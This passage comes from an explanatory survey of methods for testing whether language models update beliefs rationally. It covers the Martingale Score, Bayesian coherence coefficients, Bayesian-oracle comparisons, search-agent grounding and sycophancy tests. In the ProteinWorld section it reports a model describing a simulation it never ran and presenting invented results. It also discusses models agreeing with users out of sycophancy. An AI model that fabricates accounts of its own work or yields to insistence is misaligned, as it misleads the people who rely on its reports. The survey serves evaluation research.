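| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 77.0% | 49.8% → 50.0% | 28.2% → 25.1% |
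| Qwen3-235B | 69.9% → 69.9% | 51.8% → 52.1% | 21.4% → 20.2% |

On the common-sense questions, voting appeared to lower the scores of three of the four models tested by more than 20 points. That could happen only if many votes were nearly tied, but the majority answer changed between temperatures in just 1.5% of cases, so the drops may come from the way the software counted answers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried weighting votes by confidence and by predicted popularity. Another rule, Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that gets more votes than people expect. Suppose 80% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but people predict on average that 92% will. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the expected 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". The rule works when an informed minority knows that most people are wrong. No rule consistently beat a single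 answer across the four sets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of Surprisingly Popular's pick was right 80% of the time. But the exam's makers chose questions that leading models had failed, so reversing almost any rule would do well there.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to models making the same mistakes. On a set of maths problems, when several models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. To test whether shared knowledge was the only cause, the researchers showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Models were also better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were correct.

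With 100 questions or fewer per set, the experiment could miss gains of several points. Its yes-or-no format may also be harder for voting than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest when they call it the most favourable case, because with two options every wrong vote goes to the same answer. On an open question, a correct answer with 40% of the votes can win if the wrong answers are scattered. This may be why voting helps in mathematics even when nobody checks the answers.

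*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning. Reasoning made wrong answers agree more often, which hurts voting, but also made them rarer. In 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, weighting votes by confidence never significantly improved on a plain majority.

Models from different companies still disagree on many practical questions. The forum post *Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact checks* compares five systems built on models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each system sorted each claim into one of four categories. This produces more disagreement than a true-or-false choice, because two systems may differ only in how they use the middle categories. When one system labels a claim true and another labels it false, at least one is wrong, and an evaluator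 has good reason to look for outside evidence.

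## Watching beliefs move during reasoning

Tests of coherence and mutual predictability compare answers that a model gives at one time. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their stated beliefs can change as they reason. An evaluator can check those changes for signs that a model is defending its first impression instead of weighing the arguments.

### Changes of mind that one can foresee

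A woman thinks there is a 70% chance that a parcel will arrive today, and she is about to check the tracking page. She puts a 75% chance on the page showing the parcel on a van, which would raise her estimate to 90%. Otherwise, her estimate would fall to 10%. Her average estimate after checking is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%,

the same as before. If the average were 80%, she would already have reason to say 80%.

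A Bayesian is someone who revises probabilities by the laws of probability as evidence arrives. The **Martingale property** is the rule that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals their present belief. It is the expected-evidence rule from the consistency checks, applied to evidence that has not come in yet. The woman will probably raise her estimate, but a rise would be 20 points and the less likely fall would be 60, so the average change is zero.

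Reasoning brings in no outside evidence. A perfect Bayesian would learn nothing from it, because it would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knew. People and language models cannot do that, so the results of their reasoning are new information to them, and the same argument applies. Anyone who knows that ten minutes of thought will leave them more confident should already be more confident now.

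### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turn the property into a measurement. Across many questions, they fit a straight line that predicts the change of belief from the starting belief:

change = *M* × starting belief + constant + error.

The slope *M* is the **Martingale Score**. If *bᵢ* is the starting belief on question *i* and *dᵢ* is the change, and *b̄* and *d̄* are their averages, then

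*M* = Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)(*bᵢ* − *b̄*) / Σ(*bᵢ* − *b̄*)².

Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | −0.04 |
| 40% | 38% | −0.02 |
| 60% | 61% | +0.01 |
| 80% | 85% | +0.05 |

The numerator is 0.03 and the denominator is 0.20, so the score is 0.15. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call **belief entrenchment**, while a negative score means they tend to move back towards the middle.

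He and colleagues also tried predicting only whether a belief rises or falls, but this ignores the size of the change, and the results looked random. Size matters because, as in the parcel example, a perfectly rational person can expect their belief to rise three times out of four.

The slope misses some violations. If a model raises all its beliefs by ten points, the change is predictable, but the slope is zero because the constant absorbs the shift. Evaluators should therefore report the constant as well.

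### Six models on three kinds of question

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, all now superseded. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket. Questions about values came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the third domain, the model played a conference official deciding whether to accept a research paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

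The models reasoned either by chain of thought, writing out their reasoning step by step, or by debate, arguing against a copy of themselves. The researchers also varied the system prompt. It instructed the model either to consider that it might be wrong or to give only arguments for its existing belief, and a third condition had no system prompt. In all, there were 108 combinations, half of them with chain of thought.

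The table summarises the published scores. The averages for debate and for paper review are calculated from them.

| | Positive scores | Significantly positive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 15 | 0.037 |
| Forecasting, debate | 6 of 18 | 0 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView, chain of thought | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0.103 |
| r/ChangeMyView, debate | 17 of 18 | 4 | 0.072 |
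| Paper review, chain of thought | 15 of 18 | 15 | 0.057 |
| Paper review, debate | 18 of 18 | 11 | 0.143 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. For paper review with chain of thought, He and colleagues give an average of 0.086, which matches the published scores only if you ignore the minus signs.

These scores apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can add up over many steps. If the same slope held for ten steps and beliefs moved away from 50%, a claim that started at 60% would end at about 64% with the forecasting average and about 77% with the r/ChangeMyView average.

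The system prompts help check the measure, because a model that gives only one side of the argument should become more entrenched. This happened in forecasting with chain of thought, where the average score was 0.062 with the one-sided prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.018 with the self-critical one. In paper review, however, the one-sided prompt produced the only three negative scores, two of them statistically significant. He and colleagues do not explain this. Across all domains and both ways of reasoning, the three prompts averaged 0.082, 0.075 and 0.072, with overlapping margins of error, so telling a model to be self-critical seems to have little effect.

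When He and colleagues analyzed all the results together, they found that debate reduced entrenchment. This is plausible because debate puts both sides of the argument into the text. But in paper review, entrenchment scores were higher with debate, so an evaluator should not assume that debate helps everywhere.

DeepSeek R1 was significantly less entrenched than the other models, and when its beliefs changed, they more often moved towards the truth. It was trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, as most leading models now are. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that gives models evidence against their earlier conclusions, also found that an extended thinking mode suppressed confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B. Current reasoning models may therefore be less entrenched than older models, but He and colleagues say they have not studied such models systematically.

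A positive score does not show where in the reasoning the bias enters. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) separates writing the reasoning from drawing an answer from it, and argues that a prior belief can affect both stages. A model might list only arguments that support its prior belief, or it might list good arguments on each side and then ignore the opposing ones when it answers.

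### What the judge was rating

GPT-4o rated beliefs at each step. Its ratings correlated at 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's, 0.76 with GPT-4.1-mini's and 0.75 with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One person rated 20 problems and another rated 18, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. He and colleagues conclude that bias in GPT-4o's ratings is highly unlikely to explain their results.

The correlations are less reassuring than they look, because they compare levels of belief, while the Martingale Score depends on small changes in belief. Two judges can agree that one claim is likely and another unlikely, and still disagree about whether a belief rose by three points between two paragraphs.

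He and colleagues describe the ratings from the judge, GPT-4o, as beliefs that the tested model expresses. But their published prompt calls for GPT-4o's own probability, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each one. A positive score could therefore partly reflect one-sided text shifting GPT-4o's own estimate. The prompt also includes the whole chain of reasoning, so GPT-4o can see the conclusion while it rates the opening. An evaluator who repeats the test should ask the judge what belief the text expresses, and reveal one step at a time.

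### The link with accuracy

He and colleagues compared the absolute value of the Martingale Score with the Brier score for each combination of model, prompt and reasoning method. In forecasting, a larger absolute value was associated with worse accuracy. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On the line they fitted for chain of thought, the Brier score is slightly better than that when the Martingale Score is zero, and slightly worse when it is 0.04. The association remained after they controlled for domain, reasoning method, model and prompt.

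They describe the effect of entrenchment on accuracy as causal, but this comparison can't establish that. For instance, the one-sided prompt might worsen forecasts by suppressing relevant facts, and raise the Martingale Score only as a side effect. These models also forecast barely better than chance, so the link may differ among skilled forecasters.

In paper review, He and colleagues did not find the link. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth, since two committees that judged the same papers for a 2021 conference made decisions with a correlation of only 0.58. This explanation is reasonable, but forecasting is still the only domain in which they validated the score. They would most like to use it on r/ChangeMyView, where there are no outcomes to check it against.

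In the same paper, reasoning also made beliefs slightly more accurate on average, except with the one-sided prompt. Beliefs can therefore become more entrenched and more accurate at the same time.

### Three invented models

A model that never changed its beliefs, whatever it wrote in its reasoning, would get a perfect Martingale Score, because every change would be zero and so the slope would be zero. The score therefore can't detect complete stubbornness, even though He and colleagues introduce their paper with a stubborn person who refuses to be shown wrong. Evaluators should report both the score and how far beliefs moved, and treat a score near zero as a good sign only if beliefs moved.

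Another model is underconfident at first. It gives half of its claims a probability of 60% and the rest 40%, but 80% of the first group and 20% of the second come true. After reasoning, it corrects its probabilities to 80% and 20%. Its beliefs rise by 0.2 from 0.6 and fall by 0.2 from 0.4, so the slope is 0.4/0.2 = +2, about 50 times the average in forecasting. The Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16. The table compares this model with one that makes the same changes when its starting beliefs were already right.

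| | Claims at 60% that come true | Martingale Score | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious start | 80% | +2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Calibrated start | 60% | +2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The cautious model does violate the Martingale property, because its first answer should have been 80%. But its reasoning corrected that error, and the score cannot distinguish such a correction from entrenchment. A judge could also create the pattern by itself, if it rates a short opening near 50% because the text contains little information, then gives more confident ratings as the text grows.

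If the outcomes are known, an evaluator can separate the two cases by fitting a second line that predicts the outcome minus the starting belief from the starting belief. For the cautious model, this slope is also +2, so its beliefs moved exactly as far as they should have. For the calibrated model, it is zero, so all of the movement was a mistake. A simpler check is to track accuracy through the reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) did this for an AI forecaster that looks up information as it works. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the forecaster's average Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first recorded belief to 0.160 at the last, though higher confidence did not always mean a better forecast.

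The third invented model obeys the Martingale property, but the evaluator's readings of its starting beliefs are noisy. A reading that is too high by luck will usually precede a lower one, which looks like a retreat towards the middle. If the true starting beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25 and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope will be

−0.05² / (0.25² + 0.05²) = −0.04.

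This bias is as large as the average effect in forecasting, so a model with that much real entrenchment could appear to have none. Independent noise cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have made them too low. To remove the bias, an evaluator can measure each starting belief twice in separate sessions, then use one measurement to calculate the change and the other as the starting belief in the regression.

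### Whose expectation it is

The Martingale property concerns a reasoner's own expectation. The woman waiting for the parcel satisfies it if she herself thinks there is a 75% chance that the parcel is on a van. If the tracking page shows a van every day for a month, her estimates will rise every day, and anyone recording them will see a predictable pattern. She will have followed the laws of probability throughout, but with a wrong idea of how often vans appear.

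The same can happen in a test of a language model. A model might give 60% to some claims and 40% to others. By its own estimate, further reasoning has a two-thirds chance of supporting its first leaning, which would move the 60% claims to 90% and the 40% claims to 10%. Otherwise the reasoning would refute that leaning completely, moving the claims to 0% and 100% respectively. These estimates are consistent with the starting probabilities, since two thirds of 90% plus one third of 0% is 60%, and the same calculation for the other claims gives 40%. If further reasoning supports the first leaning every time, the model scores +3 even though it never departed from Bayes' rule.

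Almost any pattern of changes fits Bayesian updating under some set of expectations. The main exception is a belief that starts at exactly 0% and then rises. A regression across real questions uses how often things actually happened, so a slope other than zero means either that the model does not update like a Bayesian or that it has wrong expectations about what it will find. Both problems matter when judging whether a model seeks truth, because a reasoner who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction ought to notice. But they have different remedies, and the score does not distinguish between them.

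### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive another test from the Martingale property. They define the uncertainty of a belief *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at certainty. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so someone who keeps changing their mind should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

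Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both are heads.

| Tosses | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

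For a single change from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty works out as

(2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

This quantity is positive when a belief moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away, so an entrenched model shows too little movement for the certainty it gains. If starting beliefs average 50%, the mean of this quantity is −2 times the Martingale Score times the variance of the starting beliefs. The two tests then agree for a single step, so Augenblick and Rabin's test does not distinguish the cautious model from the entrenched one either.

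Their analysis of psychological biases shows that, in a simple setting with one piece of evidence, people's beliefs move too little if they give too much weight to their prior belief or too little weight to the evidence. A model with a positive Martingale Score may therefore be giving too much weight to its first view, or too little weight to good arguments of any kind.

The ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty means the same thing in any dataset, so a ratio of 1.2 is always 20% too much movement. The test can also expose a single erratic sequence of beliefs. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, roughly the amount produced by 17 swings between 30% and 70%. For averages over many sequences, Augenblick and Rabin advise using the usual statistical test only if the total movement in the data is at least 3. A change of five percentage points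 adds 0.0025 to that total, so an evaluator would need about 1,200 changes of that size.

Adding the outcome as the last belief makes the test stronger but requires labels. For example, a model whose 50% claims come true half the time could move each of them at random to 30% or 70%. Movement and the fall in uncertainty would both be 0.04, so the model would pass the test without outcomes. With outcomes included, the random moves would raise average total movement to 0.33, which is 32% more than the 0.25 expected from the model's initial uncertainty.

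Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to over 3,000 human forecasters who updated their beliefs about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that those beliefs moved 20% too much. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once the researchers removed rapid price fluctuations. The forecasters erred in the opposite direction from the language models, whose beliefs moved too little during chain of thought. But the forecasters were following news over months while the models were only reasoning, so the difference in task may explain the contrast.

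### Letting a model continue its own data

Letting the model generate the evidence itself is one way to settle whose expectation counts. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The invented patients add no new information, so the model's prediction for a real patient should be the same, on average, whether or not it invents other patients first.

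Falck and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known properties. In the simplest experiment, they gave a model 50 random zeros and ones, had it continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian program. Over 25 further values, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, though GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 further values, many more drifted out of it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They call the drift "introspective hallucinations" because a model's predictions change based only on its own output.

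Long sequences are a harsh test because a model with a 1% chance of going off track at each value has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 values. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences. The models they tested are old, and continuing a string of random digits is very different from what most people ask a chatbot to do.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, and measured the probability the model gave each option before every answer. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Much of the drift disappeared when the researchers started the sequence with a few answers the model had given in separate sessions, or when they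 trained the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones.

On questions of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its settled answer from the repeated sequence. Starting the sequence with five answers from separate sessions brought accuracy back to 78% and reduced the drift, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. Kim and colleagues point out that their method stabilises a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

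## Testing the response to new evidence and to social pressure

The Martingale Score measures whether a model's belief changes are predictable, but not whether they are the right size for the evidence. A truth-seeking model should change its beliefs when a user supplies a relevant fact, and change them more when the fact is stronger evidence, but it should not change them because the user repeats a claim more firmly.

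### One update, judged in two ways

A driver asks a chatbot why her car won't start, and the chatbot gives a dead battery a 30% probability. She then mentions that the headlights are dim. In separate chats, the chatbot says that headlights would be dim in 80% of cars with a dead battery and in 20% of cars with some other fault. By Bayes' rule, its new probability should be

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24/0.38 = 63%.

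The same calculation is easier with odds. The chatbot starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the battery is dead. Dim headlights are four times as probable with a dead battery as without one, and this factor of four is the **likelihood ratio**. Multiplying the odds by four gives 12 to 7, which is a probability of 63%.

If the chatbot answers 50%, it has raised its estimate too little given its own numbers. An evaluator can check this without knowing anything about cars. The evaluator can also use outside figures. If garage records show dim headlights in only 10% of cars with other faults, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the answer should be 77%. A chatbot that said 63% would then be consistent with its own numbers but too low according to the records.

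### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, judged models by their own numbers. They had GPT-4o write test material in ten categories, such as novelists. One item begins with a remark about literary styles, gives the evidence "I prefer reading social observers", and ends with "My favourite author is". The researchers measured the probability a model gave to each author with and without the evidence, and the probability it gave to the evidence after each author's name. They used a separate session for each measurement. For Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, the two quantities of interest are

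- expected update = ln [ P(evidence if Austen) / P(evidence if Shakespeare) ], and
- observed update = ln [ P(Austen) / P(Shakespeare) ] with the evidence, minus the same quantity without it.

A perfect Bayesian's two updates are always equal. The **Bayesian Coherence Coefficient** (BCC) is the correlation between these two updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of a pair, a piece of evidence and an opening remark. The table compares a small and a large model from each of five families, with sizes in billions of parameters. The slope is how far the model moved for each unit it should have moved.

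| Family and sizes | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4% → 67.9% |
| Pythia, 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7% → 73.7% |
| Falcon 3, 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4% → 74.3% |
| Llama 3, 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8% → 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3% → 75.8% |

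Across all the models tested, the BCC had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. It also correlated positively with scores on four of six common benchmarks, but its correlations with the other two were too weak to be statistically significant.

Even the best of these models updated less than half as far as its own likelihoods required, and about a quarter of its updates went the wrong way. The BCC cannot show that updates are too small, because correlation does not depend on scale. A model that always updated a tenth as far as it should would have a perfect BCC, so evaluators should report the slope as well. Imran and colleagues considered measuring the average error instead, but rejected it because a model that gives every token the same probability would have zero error. Its expected and actual updates are both always zero.

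Some of the shortfall may come from how the study measured it. Models updated least, relative to how much they should have, when the evidence was very improbable text, and the probability of a sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning. The study also covers only base models of up to about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for current assistants.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the BCC to probabilities that a model states and to those that a probe reads from its internal activity. The paper describes the BCC as a measure of self-consistency. This is its main limitation, because a model can be consistent with its own likelihoods even when they are wrong.

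### Comparison with a Bayesian oracle

Comparing a model's updates with an outside calculation removes this limitation. Filbry and colleagues used Dutch-book tests and found that newer models were mostly coherent within a single chat. They then compared models' updates with those of a **Bayesian oracle**, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence.

ProteinWorld is a set of invented laboratories. The model has to identify a fictional protein by choosing experiments, and the prompt gives the starting probabilities and the distribution of every measurement for every protein. In one small example, four proteins start at 25% each, and an experiment returns −1.47. The probability density of that result is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. Xylocorein's probability should therefore be 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 96.7%. With reasoning switched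 off, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 64.3% and Nebulase 35.7%. With reasoning on, it gave exactly the right answer.

The second setting is 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No outside source provides the likelihoods, so Filbry and colleagues ask the model about each pair of animal and question separately, for example whether a penguin swims. The oracle multiplies these answers, and the researchers compare the product with the model's overall judgement of how well each animal fits the game so far. Like the BCC, this setting tests self-consistency.

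They measure the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ (oracle's probability) × ln (oracle's probability / model's probability),

which is zero when the two agree. It comes to 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning. The measure penalizes a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something the oracle still considers possible. Filbry and colleagues chose it for this reason, since a scientist who discards a live hypothesis usually does more harm than one who is slow to drop a dead one.

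Without reasoning, all five models that Filbry and colleagues tested diverged substantially from the oracle after only a few experiments in both settings. These errors can compound, because a model with the wrong beliefs will also choose less informative experiments. To measure the combined effect, they ran a second oracle that chose its own experiments. By the end, the models' average probability for the true answer was more than 30 percentage points below this oracle's, and the weaker models' final accuracy at 20 Questions was close to zero. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of poor experiment choices from that of poor final beliefs.

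Reasoning removed most of the problem. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the divergence fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the oracle did. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were mainly arithmetic mistakes or happened because the model reached its reasoning limit. In 20 Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihoods have no formula and have to be estimated by simulation. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem, with divergences calculated from the published probabilities.

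| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| Divergence from the oracle | 1.07 | 4.9 | 0.00 | |

With reasoning only, the model recognised that it needed a simulation, described running one, and reported results, although it could not run one. When instructed not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being correct. With access to Python, it wrote and ran a sound simulation. Gemma did not invent results this way, so not all reasoning models have this fault.

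ProteinWorld mostly tests calculation, because the prompt includes the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Someone reading a news report or a disputed experiment has to judge those probabilities for themselves. Near-exact updating in ProteinWorld is therefore weak evidence that a model gives news reports or disputed experiments the right weight.

### Teaching a model to update

Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to imitate a Bayesian program. In each of the main task's five rounds, the model sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, stops and price, recommends one, and then learns which the user preferred. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says models without this training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest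 option. Qiu and colleagues concluded that models can learn to reason this way from examples and carry the skill over to new domains.

Training on the program's recommendations worked better than training on the users' true choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Gemma 2 9B on the flight task. The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, and the version trained on true choices did so 69% of the time. The original model was near the one third expected by chance. A likely reason is that a user's true choice in the first round reflects preferences that no one could have inferred by then.

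Agreement with the program favours the model that learned to copy it, so the pattern of mistakes is more informative. When the program-trained model was wrong, it gave an average of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the other model, the figures were 48% and 26%. Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to read each model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The program-trained model's beliefs were closer to the correct ones. Transplanting them into the other model improved its recommendations, but not to the program-trained model's level.

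### Looking for evidence

In all these tests, the model either receives the evidence or is offered a fixed kind of experiment. A model with a search engine also has to decide what to look for, whether the results are good enough, and when to stop. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench to score these decisions. Three experts annotated 190 records of models searching for answers, with more than 1,800 steps in total. They noted whether each search result was clear and whether it was sufficient to answer the question, and counted evidence as good if it was both. SeekBench scores three things besides the final answer.

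- **Groundedness** is the share of reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports.
- **Recovery** is the share of searches that have reached good evidence by a given turn.
- **Calibration**, in a different sense from the usual one, means answering when the evidence is good and only then.

Shao and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini, whose labels agreed well with the experts', annotate 28,493 more records. These came from a small Qwen model and from four search agents that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents gave more accurate final answers than the untrained Qwen model, but their reasoning was less grounded than the Qwen model's when its prompt included a few examples. Even with those examples, only 27% of the Qwen model's reasoning steps were grounded.

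Training did make the agents more willing to hold off answering. The share of records in which the model answered without finding good evidence fell from 63.1% to 35.3%, while the share in which it found good evidence and didn't answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. Waiting for good evidence matters because the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with it, compared with 8.4% when they answered without it. After a poor search result, refining the query or following up a lead helped most, and repeating the query hardly helped.

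The recovery formula also counts a search as successful if the final answer is correct, so the most accurate agent recovers best partly because of how recovery is defined. Groundedness was lowest, under 20%, for steps in which a model plans its next search. A low score there doesn't necessarily mean bad reasoning, because a plan made before the first search has no retrieved evidence to use.

### Testimony and insistence

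A user's opinion can be evidence too. Suppose the driver with the dim headlights says, "I think it's the battery." If 60% of drivers with a dead battery would say so, and 40% of drivers with another fault would too, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the chatbot should raise its probability of a dead battery from 63% to 72%. If she then says it twice more, the chatbot should stay at 72%, because someone who holds an opinion will repeat it whether or not it is right. A chatbot that treated every repetition as new evidence would reach 85%.

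**Sycophancy** is agreeing with a claim because the user made it. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer after an objection cannot distinguish sycophancy from a reasonable update, such as the move to 72%.

Sycophancy can also affect the reasoning that leads to an answer. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* describes a test with two-option questions on which the false answer is easier to argue for. When the user supported the false answer without giving a reason, models did worse and were less likely to mention, or even hint at, opposing considerations that were sounder but harder to think of. An evaluator could catch a model that reasons to one answer but gives another by comparing the two. That comparison will show no contradiction if the model never raises the opposing considerations.

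According to the essay, a model might think of a consideration without writing it down, but reinforcement learning on correct answers should discourage this. That is plausible, but the essay doesn't test it. Its text also gives no figures for the effect of the user's remark. An evaluator could repeat the test by listing the considerations on each side in advance and counting how many a model mentions with and without the remark. Adding a version in which the user backs the true answer would show whether the remark suppresses opposing points in general.

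### Separating sycophancy from deference

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of hearing an opinion from the effect of hearing it from the user. It asks a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to a named stranger ("believes"), and with the same opinion attributed to the user ("I believe"). The questions concern how a conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether an action is acceptable in a given country. The shift in probability after the stranger's opinion estimates ordinary deference, and any further shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy.

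They measure shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The last column of the table shows how far each model's published total shift would move a belief that starts at 50%.

| Model | Shift for a stranger | Further shift for the user | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 54% |

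Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion came from a stranger, whereas the Llama models shifted only when it came from the user. Without the stranger for comparison, the test would have rated GPT-4o mini almost as sycophantic as the larger Llama model. The additional shift for the user was statistically significant in all four models, though all are small and none is recent.

The comparison can underestimate or overestimate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one stranger may hint at what the user thinks, in which case the shift measured for the stranger includes some sycophancy. A user also sometimes deserves more weight than a stranger, so a larger shift for the user isn't always sycophancy. Someone describing her own symptoms, for example, knows things that a stranger doesn't, and a model would be wrong to trust them equally. The method therefore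 works best for questions on which the user has no special knowledge.

Atwell and colleagues also check whether the user's opinion moves a model closer to or further from the answer that its own probabilities imply. The opinion raised GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and lowered it by 0.104 when the model had moved too little. Atwell and colleagues call the second result being right for the wrong reason. The driver's chatbot, for example, said 50% when its own numbers implied 63%. If the driver's insistence pushes it to 60%, its error shrinks from 13 points to 3, although it has learned nothing more about the car.

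They selected cases in which the belief was already too high and then rose, so in the first result it had to end up further from the target. Their target also doesn't account for the user's opinion, so even the reasonable move from 63% to 72% would count as an error. An evaluator can avoid this by asking the model how likely the user would be to hold the opinion if it were true and if it were false, and including both answers in the calculation.

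### Sound updates from a bad starting point

A model can pass all of these tests of updating and still be wrong. Suppose the chatbot of 1543 gives heliocentrism a probability of 0.1%, then reads three independent observations that are each five times as probable if the Earth moves. Its odds rise from 1:999 to 125:999, so its probability should now be 11%. A chatbot that started at 50% would reach 99% after the same observations. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly, and neither the BCC nor a comparison with an oracle that shares their starting beliefs would reveal an error in either.

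More evidence can correct a bad starting belief. For example, two further observations of the same strength would bring the first chatbot to 76%. But a belief of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Filbry and colleagues warn about this when discussing the two proteins that Gemini ruled out, since no later experiment could have reversed that.

Bad likelihoods are harder to correct. If the chatbot assigns the same probability to astronomers' reports whether or not the Earth moves, every likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of reports will change its probability that the Earth moves. Its answers will still be consistent with its own likelihoods. An evaluator could expose the error by calculating the update separately, but only with a better estimate than the chatbot's of how reliable the astronomers are.

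## Whether the measures agree with accuracy and survive training

Researchers defend most process measures by showing that they correlate with accuracy. A sceptic can object that if this correlation is the only reason to trust a process measure, an evaluator with labelled questions should measure accuracy directly, and an evaluator without them can't check whether the correlation holds.

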